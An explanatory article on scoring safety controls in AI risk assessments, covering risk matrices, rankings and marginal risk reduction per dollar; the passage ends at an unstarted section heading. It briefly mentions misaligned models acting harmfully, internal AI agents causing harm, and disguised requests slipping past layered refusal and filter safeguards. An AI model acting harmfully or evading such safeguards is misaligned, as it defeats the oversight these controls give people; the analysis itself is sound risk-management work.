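# Relative and absolute scoring of safety controls in AI risk assessments

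## What is being scored, and what the decision needs

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong in an activity, how likely each mishap is and how much harm it would do. Factories, hospitals and utilities have long done it. Companies that build the most capable AI systems now do it too, partly because the law requires it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes how the company plans to comply with a California statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation of the public; and loss of human control over a model.

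Most assessments end in a score, such as a ranking, a colour or a number. The people who read the scores often have a safety budget to divide, and they want to know where the next dollar will do the most good. A score that accurately measures something else can lead them to spend it in the wrong place.

### Safety controls and the risk they leave behind

A safety control is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm. The field's international vocabulary, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines a control slightly more broadly, as any process, policy, device or practice that "maintains and/or modifies risk". It also notes that controls do not always have the intended effect.

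AI companies usually call a safety control a "safeguard" or "mitigation". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives examples. A company can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, watching for abuse so that staff can step in before the harm grows, or restricting access to people it trusts. It can guard against a misaligned model, one that might cause harm without anybody directing it to, by monitoring the model's actions or withholding the permissions the model would need to do damage.

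The effectiveness of these measures is mostly unknown. In older industries, practitioners know the limits of their controls from long experience. Many AI controls are recent, and some have no sustained record of real use, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

Inherent risk is the risk before anyone counts the controls. Residual risk is what remains once they do, and it can include dangers that nobody has identified. In practice the two are hard to separate. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, repeats the usual definition of inherent risk as the risk to an organisation that has taken no direct action against the danger. But it mostly uses "current risk" instead, since a real organisation has nearly always done something already. It also separates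 the residual risk an organisation is aiming for from the residual risk it actually has.

Occupational safety teams often start by rating a hazard as though no one had tried to prevent it. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) describes a procedure in which the team then rates the hazard again after adding each measure. This records what each measure was supposed to contribute.

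A spending decision, though, has to start from current risk. Existing controls can have almost eliminated a danger's enormous inherent risk, and new money can only reduce what remains. CPUC, California's utilities regulator, similarly defines baseline risk as the risk left at the start of a new funding cycle, after all the measures that utilities expect to have in place by then.

### Three formats

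Forced ranking puts every item in order and allows no ties. It shows that one control came third and another fourth, but not how large the gap between them is. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) uses the term more loosely, for ordering risks by weighted scores to get the most benefit from limited resources. NIST says this is often the default method. The same guidance describes a cruder procedure in which managers list risks from most to least impactful and add up the cost of dealing with them, starting from the top, until the money runs out.

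A colour scale is usually ordinal, meaning its levels have an order, such as low, medium and high, but no defined distance between them. The most familiar version in risk work is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a risk level, usually shown as green, yellow or red.

Organisations design these grids to suit themselves. Jensen and colleagues describe a survey of English hospitals by Kaya, Ward and Clarkson in which 99 of the 100 that replied used a five-by-five grid. The hospitals numbered the rows and columns from 1 to 5, multiplied the two numbers to give each cell a score from 1 to 25, and sorted the cells into three, four or five colour bands. They drew the bands in different places, so the 99 hospitals used 28 different matrices. Two hospitals could therefore agree on a hazard's likelihood and severity but give it different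 colours.

A quantitative risk score is a number meant to measure risk. The term covers very different things, from expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, to the hospitals' products of row and column numbers. Jensen and colleagues treat expected loss as the basic definition of risk. The hospitals' products look like measurements, but multiplying the numbers assumes that the steps between levels are roughly equal. Some organisations add them instead, which assumes that each level is about ten times the one below it.

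According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU code lets AI companies choose among several formats, including a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix in words, a matrix of percentages and sums in euros, and a probability distribution.

### Relative or absolute, ordinal or numerical

People often run two separate distinctions together. One concerns the reference point. A relative score places an item only by comparison with other items, while an absolute score sets it against a fixed standard, whatever the others score. The other distinction concerns how much arithmetic the score can bear. All four combinations exist:

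| | Order only | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | "Third of our eight controls" | A cost-effectiveness score that means something only beside another such score |
| Absolute | "High", under a written definition | An expected loss of $40m a year |

Relative and absolute scores are easy to confuse, as the priority column in NIST's template for a risk register, the list in which an organisation records its risks, shows. NIST describes priority as a relative indicator and lets the user write either 1, 2, 3 or high, moderate, low. A reader could mistake "1" for a measurement when it is only a rank, or "high" for a fixed level when it may only mean "higher than the other risks on this list".

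For years, California used the kind of score in the top right-hand cell of the table. CPUC judged safety spending by a number called risk spend efficiency, which it derived from a composite scale covering several attributes of risk. The regulator eventually concluded that the number had been of limited use. It allowed comparisons between safety measures but could not show whether any of them was worth its cost. CPUC replaced it with a benefit-cost ratio.

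Three kinds of scale allow different arithmetic. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. Low, medium and high could be labelled 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 10 and 500 equally well, so subtracting or averaging the labels is meaningless. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. In degrees Celsius, going from 10 to 20 is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as dollars, deaths or probabilities, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

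An absolute level can also contain a comparison. OpenAI's current framework places a model in Tier 2 for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. This score is absolute by the definition above, because its 2021 baseline stays fixed whatever other models can do, but it measures a difference between two situations. If several freely available models already gave novices most of the same help, a new model with that ability would still be in Tier 2. But tightening its safeguards would prevent much less harm than one would expect from its tier, because novices could use the other models instead.

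Tier 1 instead compares a model with public information and search engines, a baseline that changes over time. As more knowledge becomes public, a model with unchanged abilities offers less advantage over that baseline. OpenAI had already adopted the 2021 baseline in its 2025 framework, along with a second one for AI that speeds up AI research, which uses the company's own researchers in 2024 for comparison.

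That 2025 document also has a section on "marginal risk", which covers the case where another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it might then adjust its own requirements, under several conditions. "Marginal risk" here means the risk one model adds to a world that already contains others. It should not be confused with marginal risk reduction, which is about spending.

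### The test: marginal risk reduction per unit of cost

Marginal risk reduction is the fall in expected loss that the next unit of spending on a control buys. Let *p* be the yearly probability of a harm, *L* the loss if it happens, and *r* the fraction by which a further sum *c* would cut the probability. Then:

- expected loss = *p* × *L*
- marginal risk reduction = *r* × *p* × *L*
- marginal risk reduction per unit of cost = (*r* × *p* × *L*) / *c*

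If the money reduces the harm's severity instead of its probability, *r* applies to *L* and the result is the same. A format is useful for the decision if it leads the reader to choose the control with the highest value of the last quantity.

CPUC's benefit-cost ratio comes close to this. It divides the dollar value of the risk reduction a programme would bring by the programme's cost. But a ratio for a whole programme is an average, not a marginal figure, and the first dollars usually achieve more than the last. For example, a filter that has repaid its cost ten times over may already catch nearly everything it could, so further spending on it would reduce risk very little. The FAIR Institute's *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction* (2026) warns that simple return-on-investment figures for security often don't account for this.

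The test also determines what kind of scale a score needs. Comparing reductions across several risks requires at least an interval scale with the same unit for every risk. Calculating a reduction from a percentage cut requires a scale with a true zero. Judging whether a purchase is worth its price requires a score in dollars or in something with an agreed dollar value. Ordinal labels meet none of these requirements, which is the underlying problem with risk matrices.

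NIST's template risk register has columns for likelihood, impact, exposure (the two combined) and the cost of the planned response. The expected change in risk, the number that matters most for the decision, is an extra that some organisations may wish to add. A complete register can therefore show how large every risk is and what treating it would cost, but not how much the treatment would accomplish.

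### The largest risk, the weakest control and the best purchase

It can be a mistake to direct money to the largest risk or the weakest control. The largest risk may be one that nobody knows how to reduce cheaply. A weak control may guard against a minor danger, or may be weak because the problem is hard. NIST partly agrees, saying that the highest priority is not always the risk with the greatest exposure, though its reasons have more to do with an organisation's mission and reputation than with how much the spending would reduce risk.

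In this invented example, an AI company has four risks and $1m to spend on one of them. "Model weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. "Internal AI agents" are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own inside the company. All the probabilities take existing controls into account.

| Risk | Yearly probability | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss | Relative cut in probability from the next $1m | Marginal risk reduction |
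|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Biological misuse | 0.1% | $150bn | $150m | 2% | $3m |
| B. Cyber misuse | 20% | $200m | $40m | 30% | $12m |
| C. Theft of model weights | 2% | $4bn | $80m | 10% | $8m |
| D. Harmful action by internal AI agents | 1% | $20bn | $200m | 3% | $6m |

The cuts are relative, so spending the million on B lowers its probability from 20% to 14% and its expected loss from $40m to $28m. Spending the same million on D lowers its probability from 1% to 0.97%.

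D is the largest risk and B the smallest by expected loss, but the next million is best spent on B, where it would remove twice as much expected harm as in D and four times as much as in A. The table has no column for the quality of the present controls because the probabilities already reflect it. Suppose the safeguards against biological misuse (row A) stop half of all attempts and the controls in the other three rows stop nine in ten. Row A then has the weakest control, but spending the next million there would still reduce expected harm the least.

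All four purchases would return more than they cost, counting only one year's benefit, so a company with $4m could reasonably fund them all. If it has less, the order matters, and the best next purchase can change after each one. After the company spends $1m on B, a second million there would have to cut the remaining probability by more than about 29% to beat the $8m available from C. Otherwise, C is the better next purchase.

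The result also depends on treating a dollar of loss as equally bad wherever it falls. Many people would give extra weight to catastrophes. If the company gave each dollar lost in A and D more than double weight, D would overtake B. People who disagree about how to value losses can still use the test by changing the loss column.

Errors in the estimates are harder to deal with. If $1m would really cut the probability of cyber misuse by 20% rather than 30%, B and C would tie. AI companies also have less evidence for the relative cut than for any other figure. They have many tests of what their models can do, but as Ziosi and colleagues stress, a capability test does not measure risk. It can help someone estimate the probability column, given a good deal of further reasoning about who would misuse the model and how, but it doesn't show how much another $1m would reduce the risk.

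## Mathematical limits of colour scales and risk matrices

When estimates are this uncertain, many organisations use a risk matrix instead of numbers. This saves them from arguing over whether a probability is 2% or 3%, but it discards information, and fairly simple mathematics shows how much the loss can matter.

The best-known critique is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008). Cox took the true size of a risk to be its expected loss, and examined how well the colours on a grid can match it. A grid can give the same level to risks of very different sizes (range compression) or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks (ranking reversal).

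### What a consistent grid has to look like

Imagine a grid with probability running up the side from 0 to 1 and severity running along the bottom from 0 to 1, both in equal steps. The bottom left corner is green and the top right corner is red. Cox proposed three conditions that the colours should meet:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: if a risk's probability and severity both rise gradually, it cannot jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
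- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size get the same colour, at least at the extremes. A cell is red if it holds risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in a green cell. The rule for green is the mirror image. An intermediate colour is only for cells that lie between red and green or overlap with both in size.

The third condition applies only at the extremes because no grid could meet it in full. Risks of equal size lie along a downward-sloping curve, since a higher severity must be offset by a lower probability. The cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so these curves cut through the cells.

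Eight to Late's 2009 blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* goes through the proof. Weak consistency alone rules out any red cell that shares an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell covers severities from 0.5 to 0.75, the red cell beside it covers severities from 0.75 to 1, and both cover probabilities from 0.5 to 0.75. A risk with severity 0.74 and probability 0.74 is green and has a size of 0.55, while a risk with severity 0.76 and probability 0.51 is red but has a size of only 0.39.

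Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the bottom row and the left column. Every cell there contains some risks whose probability or severity is almost zero. Their size is almost zero too, which makes them smaller than some risks in the green corner.

Adding the other two conditions means that the whole bottom row and left column must be green, and the row and column next to them can't contain any red. This leaves only one three-colour scheme for a 3×3 grid, with five green cells, three yellow and one red in the top right corner. A 4×4 grid also has only one, with seven green cells, five yellow and four red. Few people design their grids this way. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2013) found that most of the petroleum-industry papers it examined coloured their matrices inconsistently.

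A risk matrix has the same mathematical limits even if its colours don't follow expected loss. A company that dreads catastrophes might make the rare-but-enormous corner red on purpose. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that risk has no meaning until the decision maker has said how bad each outcome would be, and that a matrix coloured by anybody else leaves this out. That complaint is fair, and the company can address it by measuring severity in units that give catastrophes extra weight. But the size of a risk is still likelihood multiplied by severity, so the same curves cut through the same cells.

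Even a grid that meets all three conditions ranks some pairs of risks wrongly. On the 3×3 grid, green risks can be as large as 0.33 and yellow ones as small as 0.11, so a green risk can be three times the size of a yellow one. Yellow and red overlap as well, so the colours show for certain which of two risks is larger only when one is green and the other red.

Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The fraction depends on the grid and on how the risks are distributed across it. If they are spread evenly, the consistent 3×3 grid can reliably compare about 12% of pairs and the 4×4 grid about 22%. If 70% of the risks are green and 2% are red, any consistent grid can reliably compare less than 3% of pairs.

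The colours are still informative despite this limitation. A yellow risk is usually larger than a green one, even when nobody can be certain that it is. Trusting the colours would work better than choosing at random as long as probability and severity were unrelated, but in practice they are often related.

### When the ratings are exactly wrong

More severe accidents tend to be rarer, partly because people have already worked hard to prevent them. The four invented AI risks follow this pattern exactly, since their order from most to least probable (B, C, D, A) is also their order from smallest to largest loss.

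Cox showed what this can do to a very simple grid. Split both axes at 0.5, and call a risk "low" if its frequency and severity are both under 0.5, "high" if both are over, and "medium" otherwise. Then suppose that all the risks lie on the line frequency = 0.75 − severity:

| Severity | Frequency | True size | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
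| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

Every medium risk on this line is smaller than 0.125, and every low risk is at least 0.125. So whenever two risks get different ratings, the matrix gives the smaller risk the higher rating. If the severities are spread evenly, this happens to four pairs in nine, and the other five are ties. Someone who followed the ratings and tossed a coin to break ties would order 28% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for someone who tossed a coin every time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in this situation.

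A negative correlation between frequency and severity makes this failure possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the two add up to 1.25 instead of 0.75, the same grid ranks the risks correctly, because the largest products land in the high cell. Users can't tell which case applies without the frequency and severity values that the matrix was meant to replace.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu looked for the problem in real data in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015). They used Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 to place twelve infections that blood transfusions can carry on a grid adapted from one used by Britain's National Health Service. The more frequent infections tended to be less severe, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity (−1 would mean a perfectly reversed order).

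The matrix did better than Cox's example might suggest, because every yellow infection was a larger risk than every green one. But it still showed a lot of range compression, since the green risks ranged from 0.003 to 3, a factor of a thousand.

Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after adding four artificial infections to the middle of the grid, where no real ones fell. They generated these from a curve fitted to the real infections. Two of them were yellow, with sizes of 0.21 and 0.50, while the TT virus, a real infection that is very common but mild, was green despite its larger size of 3. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case.

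### The four AI risks on a grid

The example from the previous section can also be placed on a 3×3 grid. The likelihood bands are under 1%, 1% to 10% and over 10% a year, and the loss bands are under $1bn, $1bn to $10bn and over $10bn. The diagonal from the rarest, largest losses to the most frequent, smallest ones is yellow, with red cells above it and green cells below.

| Risk | Likelihood band | Loss band | Expected yearly loss | Colour now | Colour after $1m | Marginal risk reduction |
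|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Biological misuse | Under 1% | Over $10bn | $150m | Yellow | Yellow | $3m |
| B. Cyber misuse | Over 10% | Under $1bn | $40m | Yellow | Yellow | $12m |
| C. Theft of model weights | 1–10% | $1bn–$10bn | $80m | Yellow | Yellow | $8m |
| D. Harmful action by internal AI agents | 1–10% | Over $10bn | $200m | Red | Yellow | $6m |

The matrix correctly shows D as the largest risk, but the colours don't show that B is still the better purchase. If a manager spends the million on D, the fall to 0.97% is just enough to move D into the lowest band and turn it yellow. D is still the largest risk on the list, with an expected loss of $194m, but it now has the same colour as B, which is about a fifth of its size.

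If the manager had chosen B, the fall to 14% would not have changed the colour. This matters because organisations use matrices to check their controls as well as to choose them. *Risk matrices* (Pickering and Cowley, 2010) lists re-rating a risk to show that a control works as one of the common uses. By that standard, the spending on D succeeded and the spending on B would have achieved nothing. Valuing a reduction more because it changes a colour is the boundary-crossing effect. Experiments would have to test whether real readers make this mistake.

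The colour change mostly reflects where the boundaries between likelihood bands were set. Spending on B would turn it green if the top band started at 15% instead of 10%, and spending on D would leave it red if the bottom band ended at 0.5% instead of 1%. Moving these boundaries would not change the effect of either purchase on the risk.

D would also turn yellow, without any spending, if the assessors split it into two scenarios with a probability of 0.5% each. The combined expected loss would still be $200m. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard on risk assessment techniques, which states that risks in a matrix cannot be added up, so no number of low risks counts as a medium one.

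A small change in the figures would also produce a ranking reversal. If D's loss were $12bn, its expected loss would be $120m, which is less than A's $150m, but D would still be red and A yellow.

The grid meets Cox's first condition, since no red risk is below $100m a year and no green one is above it. It fails betweenness, because a risk with a probability of 0.99% and a loss of $9.9bn is green, and a small rise to 1.01% and $10.1bn makes it red. Cox's theorem, which he derived for equal steps, allows only one 3×3 colouring. That colouring would make D yellow and both A and B green. The best purchase would then be green, which usually means existing controls are good enough.

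### Vague bands and lost uncertainty

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems, many of which concern how people fill in the grid more than the grid's geometry.

Some ranking errors come from frequency bands with no upper limit. Krisper repeats an example from Cox based on a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency band, so only the size of each leak separates them, and the ten-pound leak gets the higher rating. But the smaller leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

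Other bands have unclear edges. The car industry's safety standard separates situations that most drivers meet a few times a year from those an average driver meets once a month or more, so it is unclear where something that happens six or eight times a year belongs. The choice of band affects the component's safety level, and according to Krisper a drop from the highest level to the next halves the development effort, which gives a company a strong reason to argue about the wording.

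A band also hides how sure the assessor was. On the AI grid, an expert who is confident that the yearly probability is 2% picks the middle row, and so does one who thinks it could be anything from 0.2% to 20% but has to choose one row. The two risks look identical on the grid, although the second might be worth studying before anyone spends money on reducing it.

For spending decisions, the most important item on Krisper's list comes from research in finance, which proposed properties that a good measure of risk should have. If the risk doubles, the measure should double, and if some effort lowers the risk, the measure should fall by a corresponding amount. Colours have neither property. D changed colour after falling by only 3%, while B fell by 30% and stayed the same colour.

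Krisper concludes that organisations should replace matrices with fully quantitative methods, but accepts that these share some of the same problems. Like matrices, they can leave out an important factor, and their users may wait years to learn whether an estimate was any good.

### What better design can fix

Many of these faults come from poorly designed grids, and designers have proposed better ones. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic axes, on which each band is a fixed multiple of the one below. These axes separate risks better when the risks vary enormously in size.

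Suppose every band on both axes has a definite top and bottom, and its values are ten times those in the band below. Each cell then covers a hundredfold range of risk. All the cells on a diagonal running down from left to right cover the same range, and the range for the next diagonal up starts ten times higher. If each diagonal has a single colour, and the colours get more serious going up, a smaller risk can be rated above a larger one only if the larger is less than ten times the smaller. Two yellow diagonals between green and red are enough to satisfy betweenness as well.

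Colours that followed the diagonals would have prevented the reversal in the blood data. That grid had tenfold bands, but it gave the TT virus a lower-risk colour than the two artificial infections, which were one diagonal below it.

Logarithmic axes do little to reduce range compression, though, because a single cell can still contain risks that differ by a factor of a hundred. When likelihood falls roughly in proportion to severity, most risks lie on one or two diagonals and get similar ratings. Levine, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, concludes that matrices are "often uninformative and occasionally misleading" in such cases.

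Another repair concerns how assessors define severity. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025), by researchers at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, compares two forecasts on a matrix that gives no warning for any outcome with a probability under 10%. The first forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather, so it triggers no warning, even though the chance of at least moderate weather is 27%. The second gives an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse, and it triggers a yellow warning.

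They propose making the categories overlap, so that "moderate" becomes "moderate or worse" and "severe" becomes "severe or worse". The forecaster gives a probability for each category and issues the highest warning that any of them triggers. The probabilities in the first forecast then become 27%, 18% and 9%, and it can no longer get a lower warning than the second. The same change would help with any harm that varies in severity, such as a cyberattack. It would not stop an assessor from splitting one risk into several rows.

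The most thorough redesign replaces the matrix's cells with a continuous diagram. Duijm recommended this in 2015, along with logarithmic scales and colours that never become less serious as likelihood or consequence rises. Goerlandt and Reniers (2016) summarise these recommendations in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*. Each risk becomes a point, and Duijm suggests drawing a box around it to show the uncertainty. This design removes range compression and the jumps at the edges of categories, and it also removes reversals if the colours follow lines of equal risk. However, it requires numerical estimates, so it loses much of the matrix's appeal.

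Even this diagram doesn't show which purchase is best. If we drew an arrow from each risk's present position to its position after the next $1m of spending, the arrow's length would show the percentage cut, not the dollars of expected loss removed, because the axis is logarithmic. B's arrow would be much longer than D's, and B is the better purchase if the money cuts D's probability by 3%. If it cut D's probability by 7% instead, D would be the better purchase, removing $14m of expected loss compared with B's $12m, but D's arrow would still be far shorter.

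The problem is worse when the grid has no arrows. Suppose the next $1m would cut B's probability by 10% instead of 30%. The purchase would then be worth $4m and C would become the best choice, but every risk would still start in the same place on the grid. No choice of bands, axes or colours can tell the two situations apart, because neither axis measures how much the money would reduce each risk.

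In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) say that the best allocation of resources depends on far more than likelihood and consequence, a passage that Vatanpour and colleagues quote. Wall adds that a manager needs to know how much each option reduces risk and what it costs.

### Matrices for discussion and screening

Defenders of risk matrices usually argue that people should not rely on a matrix to allocate money. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's criticisms but argues that most of them apply only when people use a matrix by itself, which Talbot says is rare. On this view, a matrix keeps a workshop discussion on track and helps people agree on which risks need attention first. The risk manager then decides what to do about those risks with the help of other tools, including an estimate of the costs and benefits of each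 measure.

Even a rough estimate can separate two risks that differ by a factor of a thousand, as some of the green infections did. Talbot therefore goes too far in saying that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of randomly chosen hazards. In another article, Talbot describes five hypothetical risks that all rate as medium, with expected losses from $9,000 to $10m. A sixth rates as high, although its expected loss of $90,000 is smaller than those of three of the medium risks.

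Matrices are easier to defend as an aid to discussion. Vatanpour and colleagues also think that building one can start a useful conversation about what might go wrong and how prepared the organisation is. But the format influences what people talk about. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk software, argues that time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent identifying the critical controls and making sure they are reliable.

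Screening risks is harder to keep separate from deciding what to spend money on. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Risk Matrices* says one advantage of a matrix is that "attention can be focused where it will have most benefit", and also mentions targeting resources for risk reduction. But if the AI company considered only its red risks when looking for things to buy, it would never consider B.

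A matrix can still be a sound way to discard risks that are too small to matter, because no control can remove more expected loss than a risk has. If no green risk can have an expected loss above $1m a year, no control for one can save more than that, and a company choosing among purchases worth $3m to $12m can safely ignore the green risks. This works only if the bands have numerical limits, including ceilings on the top bands, and those limits are low enough. On the AI grid, a green risk can have an expected loss of almost $100m, more than twice B's entire expected loss, so discarding the green risks could mean discarding the best purchase.

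Cheap fixes are an exception even to this rule, because a small benefit can still be large relative to its cost. Talbot gives the example of staff slipping on water from a leaking kitchen pipe. The assessors raise the risk from very low to low, which would still leave it near the bottom of any list. But calling a plumber would probably cost very little.

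## Mathematical limits of rankings and numerical scores

A company that doesn't use a colour-coded risk matrix can rank its risks or controls, which requires no bands, or give each one a numerical score. Both methods avoid some of the matrix's faults but have others.

### What a forced ranking leaves out

The four invented AI risks rank D, A, C, B by expected loss, but B, C, D, A by what the next $1m would achieve. Of the six possible pairs, only A and D stay in the same order, with D ranked above A both times.

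In the example, the largest expected loss is five times the smallest, but the largest fraction that $1m removes (30% for B) is fifteen times the smallest (2% for A), so the fractions affect the spending order more than the losses do. Ranking risks by size would give the right order if $1m removed about the same fraction of each.

Ranking purchases by marginal risk reduction per dollar works much better. If a manager has to choose one purchase, a correct ranking identifies the best one, but it doesn't show how much better that purchase is than the others or whether it is worth making. The order would still be B, C, D, A if the four purchases reduced risk by $12m, $11.9m, $11.8m and $11.7m, and the choice would then hardly matter. The order would also be the same if they reduced risk by $12m, $0.3m, $0.2m and $0.1m, though only B would then repay its $1m cost.

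A forced ranking of eight controls also always puts one first and one last, even if all eight stop about 99.9% of attempts to cause harm or all eight stop fewer than half. A reader who sees only "eighth of eight" can't tell whether the control is excellent but slightly worse than the others, or useless, and may spend money on it either way.

The order can depend on how the assessors drew up the list. Splitting D into two equal scenarios, which turned it yellow on the grid, also moves A to the top of the ranking by size, although A has not changed. Konisky writes that comparative risk assessments, in which governments and communities rank hazards to set priorities, differ in many details of their design, and that these differences profoundly affect the results.

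Ranking might still be a good way to collect opinions if people order things more consistently than they rate them, but only experiments can show whether they do.

### Spending from the top of a list

Commercial risk software often ranks risks by a simple formula, such as probability × impact or threat × vulnerability × consequence. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets to Expensive Risk‐Reduction*, simulated how well such rankings guide spending. The conditions favoured the formulas because the components of each risk were independent and evenly distributed, and no measure affected what another could achieve. Even so, the formulas sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible with the same budget.

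Cox also tried ranking the measures by risk reduction per unit of cost. This ranking achieved 98% to 100% of the possible reduction at every budget except the smallest.

Ranking by size does even worse in the four-risk example. Suppose the company has $2m and can make one $1m purchase per risk. If it ranks the risks by expected loss, it spends the money on D and A and removes $9m of expected loss, which is 45% of the $20m it would have removed with the best choice, B and C. The shortfall is larger than in the simulations partly because the largest risks in the example are also the hardest to reduce.

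In *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, Rozell (2015) also finds simple ranking systems inconsistent with quantitative assessment. Rozell recommends using simple numerical models and having managers review the results.

Ranking projects by benefit per dollar is exactly optimal if the projects are divisible, so that a company can fund any fraction of one and get the same fraction of its benefit, and independent, so that no project changes what another achieves. Suppose a plan spends money on one project while another with a higher benefit per dollar is not fully funded. Moving a dollar to the better project would remove more risk at the same total cost, so the original plan was not optimal. If returns diminish as spending rises, the company can treat each increment of spending on a project as a separate project, and the argument still works.

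Real projects often can't be divided. Suppose a company has $10m and three options:

| Project | Cost | Expected loss removed | Removed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $6m | $15m | $2.50 |
| Y | $5m | $11m | $2.20 |
| Z | $5m | $10.5m | $2.10 |

If the company works down the list, it buys X and has $4m left, which is not enough for Y or Z. Buying X removes $15m of expected loss, while buying Y and Z instead would remove $21.5m.

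This problem shrinks as budgets grow. The loss from working down the list is always less than the benefit of the first project that doesn't fit, which matters little to a company that can afford fifty projects. This probably explains why Cox's better index fell short only when the budget covered very few risks.

Dependence between projects is a more serious problem. In *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (2009), Cox compares two common rules for spending a safety budget: choosing the set of measures with the greatest total benefit, and working down a priority list until the money runs out, as in the cruder procedure that NIST describes. The two rules conflict when the benefits of the measures are uncertain and correlated. According to Cox, the scoring systems used for terrorism, environmental hazards, software vulnerabilities and business risks generally ignore these correlations,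 and organisations would do better to choose measures together as a portfolio.

Suppose a company can afford two of three monitoring tools. Each guards against a different danger and has a 50% chance of working. Tools 1 and 2 would each remove $10m of expected loss if they worked, but they rely on the same untested method, so either both work or neither does. Tool 3 would remove $9m and uses an unrelated method. If the company follows a priority list, it buys tools 1 and 2, which have an average benefit of $10m but a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Tools 1 and 3 have an average benefit of $9.5m but only a 25% chance of achieving nothing.

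Which pair is better depends on the buyer. A company that cares only about expected loss should still buy tools 1 and 2, because average benefits add up whether or not they are correlated. Cox's argument assumes a buyer who maximises expected utility, which can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. But even a buyer who cares only about expected loss can't rely on a ranked list when several controls guard against the same danger.

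### Layered controls and shared failures

AI companies often use several controls against the same danger. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request, and a separate filter might check any answer it does give, so someone who wants to cause harm has to get past both.

Suppose each of two controls misses 10% of attempts. If their failures are independent, then out of 10,000 attempts the first control misses 1,000 and the second misses 100 of those, so 1% get through. Halving either control's miss rate reduces the share that gets through to 0.5%.

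If half of each control's misses have a shared cause, such as a style of disguised request that neither detects, those 500 attempts get past both controls. Each control also misses 500 of the other 9,500 attempts for unrelated reasons, and about 26 of these get past both by chance. In total, about 526 attempts, or 5.3%, get through. Halving one control's unshared misses lowers that total by only 2.5%, to about 513.

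Each control's own score is a 10% miss rate in both situations, yet more than five times as many attempts get through when the failures overlap. The effect of an improvement can vary even more. In each row of the next table, the company improves one control so that it misses 750 attempts instead of 1,000:

| Situation | Which misses the company fixes | Attempts past both controls, before | After | Cut |
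|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | Any | 100 | 75 | 25% |
| Half of misses shared | Unshared ones | 526 | 513 | 2.5% |
| Half of misses shared | Shared ones | 526 | 276 | 47.5% |

The improved control's score falls from 10% to 7.5% in each case. But when failures overlap, fixing the shared weakness in just one control stops 250 more attempts, while fixing its other weaknesses stops 13 more. Adding a third control with the same weakness would not help much either, since the 500 attempts that exploit that weakness would still get through.

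A better score for a layered control is its miss rate on the attempts that have got past the other layers. The second control misses 10% of those attempts in the independent case and 53% in the overlapping case, a difference that testing each control by itself can't show.

Even when controls fail independently, ranking them from strongest to weakest can lead a company to improve the wrong one. If one control misses 10% of attempts and another misses 50%, then 5% get past both. Lowering the stronger control's miss rate by one percentage point, to 9%, reduces that total to 4.5%. Lowering the weaker control's by one point, to 49%, reduces it only to 4.9%. The first reduction is five times as large because the weaker control lets through half of what the stronger one misses, while the stronger control lets through only a tenth of what the weaker one misses.

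Improving the stronger control isn't always the better choice, though, because a point may be much harder to gain there. Halving either miss rate has the same effect. If the two controls guard separate entrances instead of standing one behind the other, an attacker who knows about both will choose the entrance with the weaker control, so improving the stronger one achieves nothing. The ranking of the two controls is the same in every version of the example.

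### The risk priority number

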